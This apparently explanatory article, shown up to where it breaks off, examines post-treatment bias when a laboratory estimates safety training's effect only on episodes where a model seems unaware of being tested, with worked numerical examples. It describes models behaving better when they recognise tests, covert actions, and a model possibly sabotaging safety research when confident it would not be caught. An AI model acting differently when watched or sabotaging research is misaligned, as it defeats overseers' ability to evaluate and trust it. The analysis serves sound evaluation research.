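# Post-treatment bias when the effect of safety training is estimated only on episodes where a model seems unaware of being tested

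## Safety training, evaluation awareness and the causal terms needed

Safety training is further training meant to make a large language model refuse harmful requests and behave honestly when it acts on its own. A laboratory can estimate its effect by running the same test prompts on the model before and after the training and counting how often each version misbehaves. Post-treatment bias is an error that can arise in this comparison when the laboratory keeps only some of the runs, selected by something the training changed.

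Suppose, with invented numbers, that the laboratory runs an untrained model and a safety-trained model on the same 1,000 prompts. The untrained model misbehaves on 300 of them and the trained model on 150. The trained model also recognises 400 of the prompts as tests, while the untrained model recognises 100. Part of the improvement may therefore be good behaviour that appears only when the model recognises a test. To exclude that part, someone at the laboratory proposes dropping every run in which the model recognised the test and comparing the trained model's remaining 600 runs with the untrained model's remaining 900.

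Analyzing only the runs where the model seems unaware of being tested is attractive because it needs no new experiment, only labels on existing runs. It also looks like the ordinary practice of holding a disturbing factor constant. If no run in either group involved recognition of a test, then recognition apparently cannot explain a difference between the groups. The proposal would also let a laboratory use results it might otherwise discard. Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's decision not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one set of staged scenarios, because the model had so often remarked that they were tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment for the same reason. Dropping some runs seems a smaller loss than dropping the whole test, but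 this does not establish that the remaining runs give the right answer.

Something like the laboratory's case arose in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic rated the model highly on its own alignment metrics, and that signs of test recognition appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model's internal recognition of tests "grew more salient during training". The parallel is loose because the safety claims mostly compare Sonnet 4.5 with earlier Claude models, not with itself before one stage of training. But both elements of the problem were present, since behaviour improved and test recognition increased.

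### Evaluation awareness and how researchers detect it

An episode is one run of one model, from a single prompt to the final action or answer. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, in a given episode, that it is or may be under test. The term covers only this recognition, not any change in behaviour that may follow. Awareness is verbalised when the model states it in its reasoning or answer. It is latent when it is present but appears nowhere in the text, though it may still affect what the model does.

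Researchers usually look for evaluation awareness in one of three ways. The most common is to have a second language model judge the first one's output. Heidari and colleagues had their judge score each output from 0 to 3, where 0 means no sign of awareness, 1 a weak or ambiguous sign, 2 an explicit statement, and 3 a change of strategy in response. They told the judge to choose the lower score in unclear cases. A laboratory that wants an aware/unaware label has to choose a cut-off on such a scale.

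Researchers can also show the model a transcript, or stop it partway through a task, and ask whether the situation is a test or real use. The timing matters because asking before the task may create the suspicion the question is meant to measure. Survey researchers face a similar problem. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2023) analyses the trade-off between measuring a characteristic after the treatment, which may already have affected it, and asking about it beforehand, which can change how people react to the treatment.

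The last way is to examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt stated that the model was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They subtracted the evaluator prompt's activations from the real-user prompt's, averaged the 16 differences and scaled the result to length one, which gave a direction in the space of activations. They then scored new prompts by projecting their activations onto that direction. A high score means that the network represents the prompt as real use, and a low score that it represents it as a test. This kind of detector is called a probe, and it works without any statement from the model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that its measures were barely correlated. Since the methods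 can disagree about the same model, whether an episode is labelled "unaware" depends on the method used.

### Potential outcomes on one prompt

Let T be 1 if the model has had safety training, A be 1 if it is aware of being tested, and Y be 1 if it misbehaves. Each is 0 otherwise. X is the prompt.

In one example prompt, the model plays a bookkeeping agent who must close a company's monthly accounts within the hour. The ledger is off by £4,000, and the agent has permission to post entries without review. Misbehaviour means inventing an entry to make the books balance. The model without safety training takes the situation as real and invents the entry. The safety-trained model notes that the scenario looks staged and reports the discrepancy.

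Statisticians describe such a case with potential outcomes, the results that would follow under each possible treatment. A(t) is the awareness that would arise if model t ran on this prompt, and Y(t) is the misbehaviour that would follow. Y(t,a) is the misbehaviour that would follow if model t ran on the prompt with its awareness fixed at a, even if A(t) differs from a.

| Quantity | Meaning for the bookkeeping prompt | Value |
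|---|---|---|
| A(0) | Does the untrained model recognise a test? | 0 |
| A(1) | Does the trained model recognise a test? | 1 |
| Y(0) | Does the untrained model invent the entry? | 1 |
| Y(1) | Does the trained model invent the entry? | 0 |
| Y(0,0) | The untrained model, kept unaware | 1, the same as Y(0) |
| Y(1,1) | The trained model, made aware | 0, the same as Y(1) |
| Y(1,0) | The trained model, kept unaware | not observed |
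| Y(0,1) | The untrained model, made aware | not observed |

Two of the values in the table depend on what Peng Ding's textbook, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), calls composition, the assumption that Y(t) equals Y(t,A(t)). This means that fixing awareness at the value it would have taken anyway does not change the outcome. The assumption is reasonable as a definition, though a clumsy method of fixing awareness could violate it in practice.

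If Y(1,0) is 0, the trained model would have reported the gap even if it had taken the situation for real, so the training improved its conduct on this prompt. If Y(1,0) is 1, the trained model would still falsify the ledger whenever it saw no sign of a test, so all of the improvement on this prompt came from recognizing the test. We cannot tell from the ordinary runs which value is correct, because the trained model was aware of the test on this prompt.

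Dropping the aware episodes does not settle the question either. The bookkeeping prompt stays in the untrained model's group, where it counts as misbehaviour, but drops out of the trained model's group. The laboratory must then use other prompts to infer what the trained model would have done on this one.

### Treatment, mediator, confounder and collider

The treatment (T) is what the investigator changes, here from the untrained model to the trained one. The outcome (Y) is what the investigator wants to explain, here misbehaviour. A mediator is a variable on the causal path from treatment to outcome. Awareness (A) is a mediator if training makes the model more likely to recognise tests and recognising them makes it behave better (T → A → Y). Training may also affect behaviour through routes that don't involve awareness (T → Y). If training acts through both routes, "the effect of training"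 needs further definition.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. In the laboratory's case, the likely confounder is how staged a prompt looks (U). An unguarded ledger with an hour to go is a strong temptation, and also the kind of scenario that test designers write. Such prompts may therefore draw more misbehaviour from a model that takes them as real, and may also be recognised as tests more often. Both models face the same prompts, so U cannot confound training with misbehaviour, but it can confound awareness with misbehaviour. A difference between aware and unaware episodes may then reflect the prompts as much as the awareness.

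A collider is a variable that two others both affect. Awareness is a collider as well as a mediator, since it depends on both the training and how staged the prompt looks (T → A ← U). A collider causes no bias unless the analysis selects on it. Training and stagedness are unrelated across all 1,000 prompts but become related among unaware episodes, because the trained model recognises many staged-looking prompts that the untrained model misses, so those prompts drop out of only the trained model's group.

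*Post-treatment problems* (2025) describes the same problem in a study of community policing. Some communities in the programme never put it into practice, which dilutes the measured effect on crime. An analyst who responds by studying only the communities that implemented it well can introduce bias, because good implementation depends both on the programme and on other features of a community that may also affect crime. Selecting on implementation can therefore make the programme and crime associated for reasons unrelated to the programme's effect.

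A post-treatment variable arises after the treatment and may be affected by it. Here the treatment is safety training, so the model's awareness of being tested and the length of its reasoning are both post-treatment variables. The wording of the prompt is not, because the laboratory fixed it before either model ran. Awareness is post-treatment however early in an episode it is measured. Even if a probe reads the activations before the model writes its first word, those activations come from weights that the training altered.

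This distinction separates the laboratory's proposal from a similar-looking argument about Sonnet 4.5. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the commentator thezvi noted that behaviour had also improved in parts of the evaluation where the model lacked context and could easily have met the identical situation in real use. That argument selects by scenario, so every model is compared on the same scenarios, though a reader may doubt that the model really could not tell it was being tested. The laboratory's proposal drops episodes where a model seems aware of being tested. This selection depends on how each model responded, so the two models can end up being compared on different scenarios.

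### What the laboratory is comparing

Ding and Li (2017), in *Causal Inference*, define a causal effect as a comparison of potential outcomes for the same set of units under different treatments. In a drug trial, each unit is a patient who gets either the drug or the placebo, so one of the two potential outcomes is always missing. Randomisation makes the drug and placebo groups alike on average.

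Here the unit is the prompt. Unlike the drug trial, the laboratory can run both models on every prompt, so the two sets of prompts are identical. A difference between the models over all 1,000 prompts therefore cannot come from differences in difficulty, subject or how staged the prompts are. It could still come from chance, since a language model normally picks its words partly at random and the same prompt can turn out differently on a second run. Repeated runs address this by estimating each model's rates of misbehaviour and awareness on each prompt.

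This balance covers only what the laboratory assigns, which is the model that runs on each prompt. The laboratory does not choose in which episodes the model turns out to be aware of being tested. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), a study of how the organisation of a group of AI agents affects the safety of its work, makes the same distinction. It treats the total effects of the forms of organisation as causal because it assigned those forms at random. It does not treat as causal the share of an effect that it attributes to the agents' testing and fixing of problems, because it only observed those behaviours.

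The treatment also needs a narrow definition. Most laboratories will compare one trained checkpoint (a saved state of the network) with one untrained checkpoint. A second safety-training run on the same recipe, with the examples in another order, would produce a somewhat different model, perhaps with a different rate of awareness. One of the standard assumptions Ding and Li list is that a treatment has only one version, but "safety training by this method" has as many versions as there are possible runs. The comparison therefore satisfies the assumption only if the treatment is defined as this particular trained checkpoint. More prompts make the estimate for the two checkpoints more precise, but measuring how much the results vary between runs requires more training runs.

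The same limit applies more broadly to comparisons of published models. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) follows twelve checkpoints of OLMo 3, an openly released model. On one benchmark, the share of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.9% at the end of one training branch and 7.6% at the end of another, which trained the model to reason at length. The study does not attribute the gap between the branches to reasoning training, because the branches also differed in their data and objectives.

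### Where the warning comes from

Ding's textbook calls it a rule of thumb not to condition on a post-treatment variable when estimating an average effect, and traces this advice to the statisticians William Cochran in 1957 and Paul Rosenbaum in 1984. To condition on a variable means to compare only cases that share a value of it, which can happen without any explicit adjustment. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives the example of a study of education and wages that uses data on employed people only. Education affects who has a job, so restricting the data this way conditions on a post-treatment variable. A laboratory also does this if it deletes episodes where the model seems aware of being tested while cleaning its data.

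The error can create an apparent effect where none exists. *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects* describes a randomised trial in which an aggressive treatment reduces the number of patients who develop kidney failure but has no effect on any patient's risk of a heart attack. Among the patients who do develop kidney failure, heart-attack rates still differ by six percentage points between the two arms, because the treatment changed which patients were in that group.

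The laboratory wants to remove the part of training's effect that runs through awareness, not estimate the average effect over all episodes, so the rule does not by itself rule out its proposal. For linear models, *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) splits post-treatment bias into two components. One comes from blocking the path through the mediator, which is what the laboratory intends. The other is unintended and arises through other mechanisms, including selection on a collider. The proposal works only if this second component is absent or small.

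## What the effect of training can mean when awareness changes too

The laboratory needs to choose which effect of training it wants to estimate before it can tell whether unaware episodes alone give the right answer. Statisticians have defined several effects, and these can differ widely when training changes awareness and awareness changes behaviour. The invented misbehaviour rates below illustrate them all.

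| | Misbehaviour when unaware | Misbehaviour when aware | Share of episodes aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Trained model | 30% | 5% | 60% |

Each misbehaviour rate is what the laboratory would find if it could fix the model's awareness on every prompt. For example, the 40% is E[Y(0,0)], where E is the average over all prompts and repeated runs. The example assumes that awareness is unrelated to difficulty, meaning how strongly a prompt tempts a model to misbehave. Ordinary runs would therefore show the same four rates, and comparing only unaware episodes would correctly find a 10-point improvement when the models are unaware, but without this assumption the comparison could give the wrong estimate.

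### Total effect and controlled direct effects

The total effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the difference in misbehaviour rate between the trained and untrained models over all episodes, with each model aware as often as it naturally is. The untrained model is unaware in 80% of episodes and aware in 20%, so its overall rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%. The trained model is unaware in 40% and aware in 60%, so its rate is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%. The total effect is −21 percentage points, where a minus sign means less misbehaviour.

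A laboratory needs the total effect if it wants to know how much training will improve the model's score on this test, for example because a customer or regulator requires a certain score. That effect would apply to real use only if the prompts were similar and each model suspected a test as often as it does in the laboratory.

A controlled direct effect is the effect of training when awareness is fixed at the same value in every episode. In symbols, it is E[Y(1,a) − Y(0,a)], with a set to 0 or 1. In the example, it is 30 − 40 = −10 points when both models are unaware and 5 − 20 = −15 points when both are aware.

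*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first published in 2001) uses a medical example to show when this kind of effect is useful. A drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which may alter how well the drug works. The total effect measures the drug's benefit to patients who go on taking aspirin as they do now. A doctor deciding whether to encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment needs to know the drug's effect at each fixed level of aspirin.

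The unaware controlled direct effect is likewise useful to a laboratory that expects to deploy the model where nothing suggests a test. The aware one would matter if the laboratory planned to tell the model in every episode that someone was monitoring it, assuming that this notice affected the model in the same way as recognising a test on its own. Based on the four rates, making the untrained model aware would lower its misbehaviour from 40% to 20%, whereas training it and keeping it unaware would lower the rate only to 30%.

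*A First Course in Causal Inference* points out that the controlled approach has no matching indirect effect. The trained model misbehaves 25 points less often when aware than when unaware, but this difference is the effect of awareness on behaviour. The effect of training through awareness also depends on how many episodes training shifts from unaware to aware.

### Natural direct and indirect effects

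The natural effects account for this shift. The natural direct effect, E[Y(1,A(0)) − Y(0,A(0))], compares the two models while awareness on each prompt stays as it was in the untrained model. If the trained model were aware in only 20% of episodes, like the untrained model, it would misbehave in 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25% of them. The untrained model misbehaves in 36%, so the natural direct effect is 25 − 36 = −11 points.

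The natural indirect effect is E[Y(1,A(1)) − Y(1,A(0))]. It is the change in the trained model's misbehaviour when only its awareness changes, from the untrained model's level to its own. Misbehaviour falls from 25% to 15%, so the indirect effect is −10 points, and the two parts add up to the total of −21. Heidari and colleagues suggest that anti-scheming training, which is meant to stop models from secretly pursuing goals of their own, may have such an indirect effect. They cite counterfactual tests in which reasoning about being evaluated made covert actions less frequent, so some of the measured improvement may come from recognising the test.

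Pearl uses the same drug to explain what the natural direct effect is for. Its manufacturer is considering a version that causes no headaches and wants to know whether it would still work. Patients on that version would take only the aspirin they would have taken without the drug. That amount varies from person to person, so no single fixed dose represents the situation.

A laboratory could face the same choice if it suspects that staged-looking examples in its training data taught the model to spot tests, and considers replacing them with more natural ones. If the replacement prevented the rise in awareness and changed nothing else, the improvement on the test would shrink from 21 points to 11, which is the natural direct effect. The 10 points lost are the natural indirect effect.

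Some statisticians object to natural effects because they depend on Y(1,A(0)), which combines the trained model's behaviour with the untrained model's awareness. *A First Course in Causal Inference* notes that no physical experiment can reveal this quantity for a patient, so a strict follower of the philosopher Karl Popper would call statements about it metaphysical. Pearl says the difficulty is that one would have to observe the same person both with and without the treatment.

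The objection has less force for language models, because the laboratory can run both the trained and the untrained model on the same prompt. But it has no reliable way to set the trained model's awareness to the value recorded for the untrained model. Estimating the natural effects from ordinary runs alone requires further assumptions.

### Why the order of the split matters

The calculation above changed the training first and the awareness second. The laboratory could instead start by giving the untrained model the trained model's awareness. Its misbehaviour would fall from 36% to 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 20 = 28%, an indirect effect of −8 points. Replacing it with the trained model would then lower the rate from 28% to 15%, a direct effect of −13 points. The total is again −21 points, but the direct and indirect effects are different from before.

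If training never makes the model miss a test it used to recognise, episodes fall into three classes: those where the model would recognise the test both before and after training, those where it would recognise the test only after training, and those where it would not recognise the test at either point.

| Class of episode | Share | Untrained | Trained | Change | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
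| Never-aware: neither model | 40% | 40% | 30% | −10 | −4 |
| Newly aware: only the trained model | 40% | 40% | 5% | −35 | −14 |
| Always-aware: both models | 20% | 20% | 5% | −15 | −3 |

Awareness doesn't change in never-aware and always-aware episodes, so their contributions count towards the direct effect whichever change comes first. In newly aware episodes, both the model and its awareness change, and misbehaviour falls from 40% to 5%. If the training changes first, the rate falls from 40% to 30% and then to 5%, which credits 10 points to training alone and 25 to awareness. If awareness changes first, the rate falls from 40% to 20% and then to 5%, which credits 20 points to awareness and 15 to training alone.

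The two routes would give the same direct and indirect effects if training lowered misbehaviour equally at both levels of awareness. In the example, it lowers misbehaviour by 10 points when the models are unaware and by 15 when they are aware. This 5-point difference is an interaction between training and awareness. Newly aware episodes make up 40% of the total, so 2 points of the overall improvement count as part of either the direct or the indirect effect, depending on the route.

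One remedy is to report the interaction separately. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* credits Tyler VanderWeele with a method that splits the total effect into four parts. Applied to the example, with the unaware state as the reference, it gives:

- −10 points from the controlled direct effect, which requires neither a change in awareness nor an interaction;
- −1 point from the interaction in the 20% of episodes where the untrained model was already aware;
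- −2 points from the interaction in the further 40% of episodes where training created awareness;
- −8 points from the change in awareness alone, at the untrained model's rates.

The two splits differ in which effect includes the −2. Pearl defines both effects relative to the untrained model, which gives a direct effect of −11 and an indirect effect of −8. These add up to −19, leaving the same 2 points unassigned. He shows that effects defined this way do add up to the total in linear models, which have no interaction.

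Studies often report the percentage mediated, which is the share of the total effect that runs through the mediator. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* includes both the change in awareness alone and the interaction that training created, which here gives 10 of 21 points, or 48%. If awareness is changed first, the share is 8 of 21 points, or 38%. The percentage depends on this choice of order, so a laboratory that reported only one figure would wrongly present it as a property of the model.

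If both models were always unaware, the effect of training would shrink from 21 points to 10, a loss of 52%. Neither of the earlier figures measures this loss. It is larger than the 48% because keeping the models unaware also removes the extra benefit of training in the always-aware episodes.

With a stronger interaction, the percentage mediated can become meaningless. Suppose that the untrained model never recognises a test and misbehaves in 40% of episodes, and would do so at the same rate if it were aware. The trained model also misbehaves in 40% of episodes when unaware, but in only 5% when aware, and it is aware in 60% of episodes. Its overall rate is 19%, so the total effect is again −21 points. The share mediated by awareness is 100% if training changes first and 0% if awareness changes first, because the rate stays at 40% until both have changed. Either way, the unaware controlled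 direct effect is zero, because training did not change how often the model misbehaves when it takes the situation as real.

### The effect among never-aware episodes

Another approach, without fixing awareness, estimates the average effect of training in episodes where neither the trained nor the untrained model would recognise the test, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A(0) = 0, A(1) = 0]. *A First Course in Causal Inference* takes this approach from the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin, who called it principal stratification. It classifies episodes by whether each model would recognise the test, so an episode's class is the same whichever model the laboratory runs. A comparison within one class therefore compares the same episodes under two treatments.

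In the example, the effect among never-aware episodes and the unaware controlled direct effect are both −10 points because awareness is unrelated to difficulty. When awareness is related to difficulty, the two effects can differ, since the never-aware episodes probably involve the least staged prompts, while the controlled effect also covers prompts on which one or both models would normally recognise a test.

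The effect on never-aware episodes can help a laboratory decide whether to trust an improvement on tests realistic enough that neither checkpoint recognises them. However, it leaves out the newly aware episodes, which contribute 14 of the 21 points in the example, and principal stratification cannot divide their change into direct and indirect parts. Which episodes are never-aware also depends on the two checkpoints. If a later checkpoint recognised more tests, fewer episodes would remain and their mix of prompts might differ, so the effects of two training methods might apply to different situations.

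### The effect in deployment

The effect in deployment is the average difference in misbehaviour between the trained and untrained models on prompts from real use, with awareness left to vary as it would there. We write it as E_D[Y(1) − Y(0)], where D marks an average over deployment prompts. A laboratory needs this effect to decide whether to replace the untrained model with the trained one.

Suppose the untrained model suspects a test in 5% of deployment episodes and the trained model in 10%, and the four misbehaviour rates are the same as before. The untrained model would misbehave in 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 20 = 39% of episodes and the trained model in 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 5 = 27.5%. Training would therefore reduce misbehaviour in deployment by 11.5 percentage points. Almost half of the 21-point improvement on the test would not appear in deployment.

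Rates near 40% would be very unusual for a deployed model, because most real conversations offer no temptation like those in a safety test. If one conversation in 100 offered such a temptation, and the models never misbehaved in the others, misbehaviour would fall from 0.39% to 0.275% of all conversations, a relative reduction of 29%, compared with 58% on the test. This calculation depends on awareness in the tempting conversations, which may be higher than the average over all conversations because tempting situations tend to look more like tests.

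Whether to release the model is a separate question from whether the training helped. It depends mainly on how often the trained model would misbehave in use, and an 11.5-point improvement does not make a 27.5% misbehavior rate acceptable.

### Which effect matters for safety

A common view is that only the unaware controlled direct effect matters for safety, because harm occurs in real use, where models mostly take the situation as real. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements at OpenAI that support the premise about how models see real use. Separate instances of GPT-5.2 judged whether transcripts from the same model were tests. They labeled 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the runs in every kind of traditional test. GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being in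 an alignment test in 0.018% of the real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of the runs in the two groups of alignment tests.

Another argument for this effect is that it may carry over from one setting to another. Pearl describes a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of thrombosis. The pill's total effect varies with how likely women are to become pregnant, while its direct effect is a more stable biological relationship. Similarly, the unaware controlled direct effect doesn't depend on how often a model recognizes that a particular test is a test.

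There is also some evidence that a model can behave worse when it is unaware of being tested. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training. Suppressing the features for fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less often and misbehave more. This result concerns the difference between the trained model's rates in the example, 5% when aware and 30% when unaware. To estimate the effect of training at either level of awareness, the researchers would also have to run the same experiment on an untrained model.

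One objection to the common view is that deployed models sometimes suspect a test. Williams and colleagues found that the real conversations their detectors misclassified as tests largely involved users informally trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) gave models system prompts indicating that they were deployed, yet the models still judged that they were being evaluated with probabilities of 15% to 55%. Those prompts came from an experiment, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary use, but they show that telling a model it is deployed may not convince it.

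If both models suspected a test equally often in deployment, the effect in the example would lie between −10 and −15 points, whatever their shared level of awareness. If they suspected one in 55% of deployment episodes, for instance, it would be −12.75. The effect can reach −21 only if training makes the model much more suspicious in deployment as well as on the test. To find how far the unaware effect is from the deployment effect, a laboratory should therefore measure awareness in real use for both models, not only for the trained one.

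Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, give a reason why training might affect awareness similarly in both settings. They distinguish suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment, such as fake-looking tool outputs, from suspicion caused by the task itself. When they ran ordinary coding tasks in their simulated environment, models struggled to tell the results from real logs. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models did recognise scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research as tests, often because the stakes were so high.

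Souly and colleagues argue that if a deployed model received the same high-stakes tasks as in the test, it would be similarly suspicious of them, so the test would still represent deployment reasonably well. Dropping the aware episodes would then discard relevant evidence, and the total effect would be closer to what the laboratory needs. The argument depends on the tasks being the same in both settings, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that models are probably not yet deployed on many of the tasks where these risks arise. Once they are, such tasks will be a less reliable sign of a test, and models may become less suspicious of them.

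The difference between test prompts and deployment prompts is a more serious problem for the common view, because holding awareness fixed does not remove it. The −10 in the example is an average over the laboratory's test prompts, and training may help more or less on the prompts that users write. Williams and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new model. One used prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. The other took a representative sample of earlier conversations and had the new model write the next reply. Among the types of misbehaviour that both methods covered and whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the first method predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time and the second 92%.

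These comparisons were between successive releases, but the same difficulty could arise when comparing one model before and after safety training. Even realistic prompts can leave large errors. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The method predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments.

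For a decision about real use, the effect in deployment is therefore the one to estimate. The unaware controlled direct effect is a reasonable substitute if models rarely suspect a test in deployment and the test prompts offer similar temptations to deployment prompts. There is better evidence for the first condition than for the second.

A single "unaware" level may be too coarse. Setting A to 0 groups episodes in which the model has not considered whether it is being tested with episodes in which it has considered this and is confident that the situation is real. Souly and colleagues note that a model might sabotage research only when highly confident that nobody would catch it. If confident episodes are common in deployment and rare on tests, a laboratory could measure the unaware effect correctly on its test and still miss the misbehaviour that matters most.

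## Why comparing only unaware episodes can mislead

The laboratory proposes an unaware-only comparison, which takes the trained model's misbehaviour rate on its unaware episodes and subtracts the untrained model's rate on its own unaware episodes. This comparison gives the right answer under some conditions, but under others it shows an improvement where there is none, or makes a real improvement look like a deterioration, because training changed which episodes remain after the aware ones are excluded.

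### An apparent gain from training that changed only awareness

Suppose training teaches a model to recognise more tests but does not change how it behaves at any given level of awareness. The laboratory runs the trained and untrained models once each on the same 1,000 prompts. On 500 prompts, neither model recognises the test (never-aware). On 300, only the trained model does (newly aware), and on 200, both do (always-aware).

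An unaware model misbehaves on 10% of the never-aware prompts and 50% of the newly aware ones. The newly aware prompts might, for example, offer unguarded access to money, which is tempting and also looks staged to a model that has learned to recognise tests. Each model misbehaves on 5% of the prompts it recognises as tests.

| Class of episode | Prompts | Untrained model misbehaves | Trained model misbehaves |
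|---|---|---|---|
| Never-aware | 500 | 50 (unaware) | 50 (unaware) |
| Newly aware | 300 | 150 (unaware) | 15 (aware) |
| Always-aware | 200 | 10 (aware) | 10 (aware) |
| All episodes | 1,000 | 210 of 1,000 (21%) | 75 of 1,000 (7.5%) |
| Unaware episodes only | | 200 of 800 (25%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |

Over all episodes, misbehaviour falls from 21% to 7.5%, a drop of 13.5 percentage points that comes entirely from awareness. In the unaware episodes, it falls from 25% to 10%, a drop of 15 points. The true effect of training on an unaware model is zero, so the laboratory's estimate would have been slightly closer to the truth if it had included every episode.

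The trained model misbehaved in 10% of its 500 unaware episodes, and the untrained model in 25% of its 800. Both rates are accurate, but the difference between them is not an effect of training. On the 500 prompts where the trained model remained unaware, the untrained model also misbehaved 50 times (10%). Its overall rate is higher because it misbehaved more often on the other 300 prompts, which are excluded from the trained model's group because training made the model aware of being tested on them.

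The size of the false gain depends on the same 300 prompts. They make up 30% of all episodes, and misbehaviour on them falls by 45 points, from 50% to 5%, which lowers the overall rate by 13.5 points. They make up 37.5% of the untrained model's unaware episodes but none of the trained model's, which all come from never-aware prompts. Misbehaviour on never-aware prompts is 40 points below the untrained model's rate on the 300, so losing the 300 from the comparison lowers the unaware-only rate by 15 points (37.5% of 40).

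In the example, the whole improvement came from recognising tests, yet it is 13.5 points with the aware episodes and 15 without them. A laboratory that calculated both results might wrongly conclude, because they are so close, that recognising tests contributed almost nothing.

### The bias identity

In symbols, the unaware-only comparison is E[Y | T=1, A=0] − E[Y | T=0, A=0]. Three steps show what it measures.

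Both models run on the same prompts, so we can write the difference between the two rates in terms of potential outcomes as E[Y(1) | A(1)=0] − E[Y(0) | A(0)=0]. The conditions differ because the first average covers the episodes that the trained model fails to recognise as tests, while the second covers those that the untrained model fails to recognise. *A First Course in Causal Inference* makes the same rearrangement for any post-treatment variable and concludes that the comparison has no causal interpretation in general unless the treatment leaves the variable unchanged.

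The composition assumption turns Y(1) into Y(1,0) and Y(0) into Y(0,0) in these episodes. The comparison becomes E[Y(1,0) | A(1)=0] − E[Y(0,0) | A(0)=0].

The last step subtracts and adds E[Y(0,0) | A(1)=0]. This is how often the untrained model, kept unaware, would misbehave in the episodes that the trained model does not recognise. The result is:

**Unaware-only comparison = E[Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | A(1)=0] + { E[Y(0,0) | A(1)=0] − E[Y(0,0) | A(0)=0] }**

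The term before the plus sign is a direct effect of training, because it compares the two models on the same episodes with both unaware. It applies only to episodes that the trained model does not recognise as tests. If training never makes a model miss a test that it used to recognise, these are the never-aware episodes.

The part in braces is the composition bias. It includes only the untrained model's behaviour, so it contains no effect of training on behaviour. It measures how much more or less the untrained model, if unaware, would misbehave in the trained model's unaware episodes than in its own. In the example, the direct effect is 10 − 10 = 0 points and the composition bias is 10 − 25 = −15 points.

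Subtracting and adding E[Y(1,0) | A(0)=0] gives another way to split the same comparison. The direct effect then covers the episodes that the untrained model does not recognise as tests, and the composition bias is the difference in how the trained model would behave between the two sets of episodes. The sizes of the two parts may change, but they still add up to the same total.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* gives a medical example of this bias. If a treatment keeps alive some weak patients who would otherwise have died, treated survivors are weaker on average than untreated survivors, so comparing the survivors' quality of life makes the treatment look worse than it is. With safety training, comparing only unaware episodes could bias the estimate in either direction, depending on whether the prompts that leave the trained model's unaware group are more or less tempting than those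 that stay.

A model may recognise a prompt as a test in one run and not in the next. When each prompt is run repeatedly, the unaware-only comparison weights it in proportion to the share of runs in which the model was unaware. Composition bias arises when training changes these weights more for some prompts than for others. Suppose the untrained model fails to recognise a prompt as a test in nine runs out of ten, and the trained model in one out of ten. The prompt still appears in both groups, but it counts for much less in the trained model's rate.

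### How far dropping episodes moves the result

A related identity gives the effect of dropping episodes on a single model's score. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) studied tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects the computation behind its answer. Researchers edit a step of the reasoning and check whether the answer changes as it should. Some researchers use only the tasks that the model originally answered correctly. Pan and Pan show that this changes the score by the covariance between passing the check and answering correctly, divided by the share of correct answers. The covariance is positive, and the score rises, if the two tend to occur together.

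This formula needs no causal assumptions and applies equally to misbehaviour and unawareness. In the example, dropping aware episodes raises the untrained model's misbehaviour rate by 4 points, from 21% to 25%, and the trained model's by 2.5 points, from 7.5% to 10%. The estimated effect of training therefore changes by 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 points, from −13.5 to −15.

A laboratory can calculate this shift from its own data because it is the difference between the two estimates. The composition bias, which is the whole 15 points, is instead the difference between the unaware-only estimate and a direct effect that the laboratory does not know.

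Filtering can shift one model's score substantially. Pan and Pan tested the language model GLM-5.3 on 1,000 arithmetic tasks, using tasks for which a program could calculate the right answer to each edited version. Keeping only the tasks the model answered correctly raised its score by 7.4 points. The number of editable operations in a task, a rough measure of difficulty, accounted for 42.8% of this gap, and Pan and Pan did not attribute the rest. A laboratory that adjusted for one visible feature of its prompts might likewise leave much of the difference between aware and unaware episodes.

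Pan and Pan want an average over all tasks, so they recommend evaluating every task where possible. The equivalent for safety training is the total effect, which includes whatever the model gained by recognising tests. A laboratory that follows this advice avoids composition bias but does not learn how training affects an unaware model.

### A shared cause is enough

In the causal graph for the example, arrows run from training (T) to awareness (A), from awareness to misbehaviour (Y), and from the features of the scenario (U) to both awareness and misbehaviour. No arrow runs directly from training to misbehaviour, because in this example training affects misbehaviour only by changing awareness.

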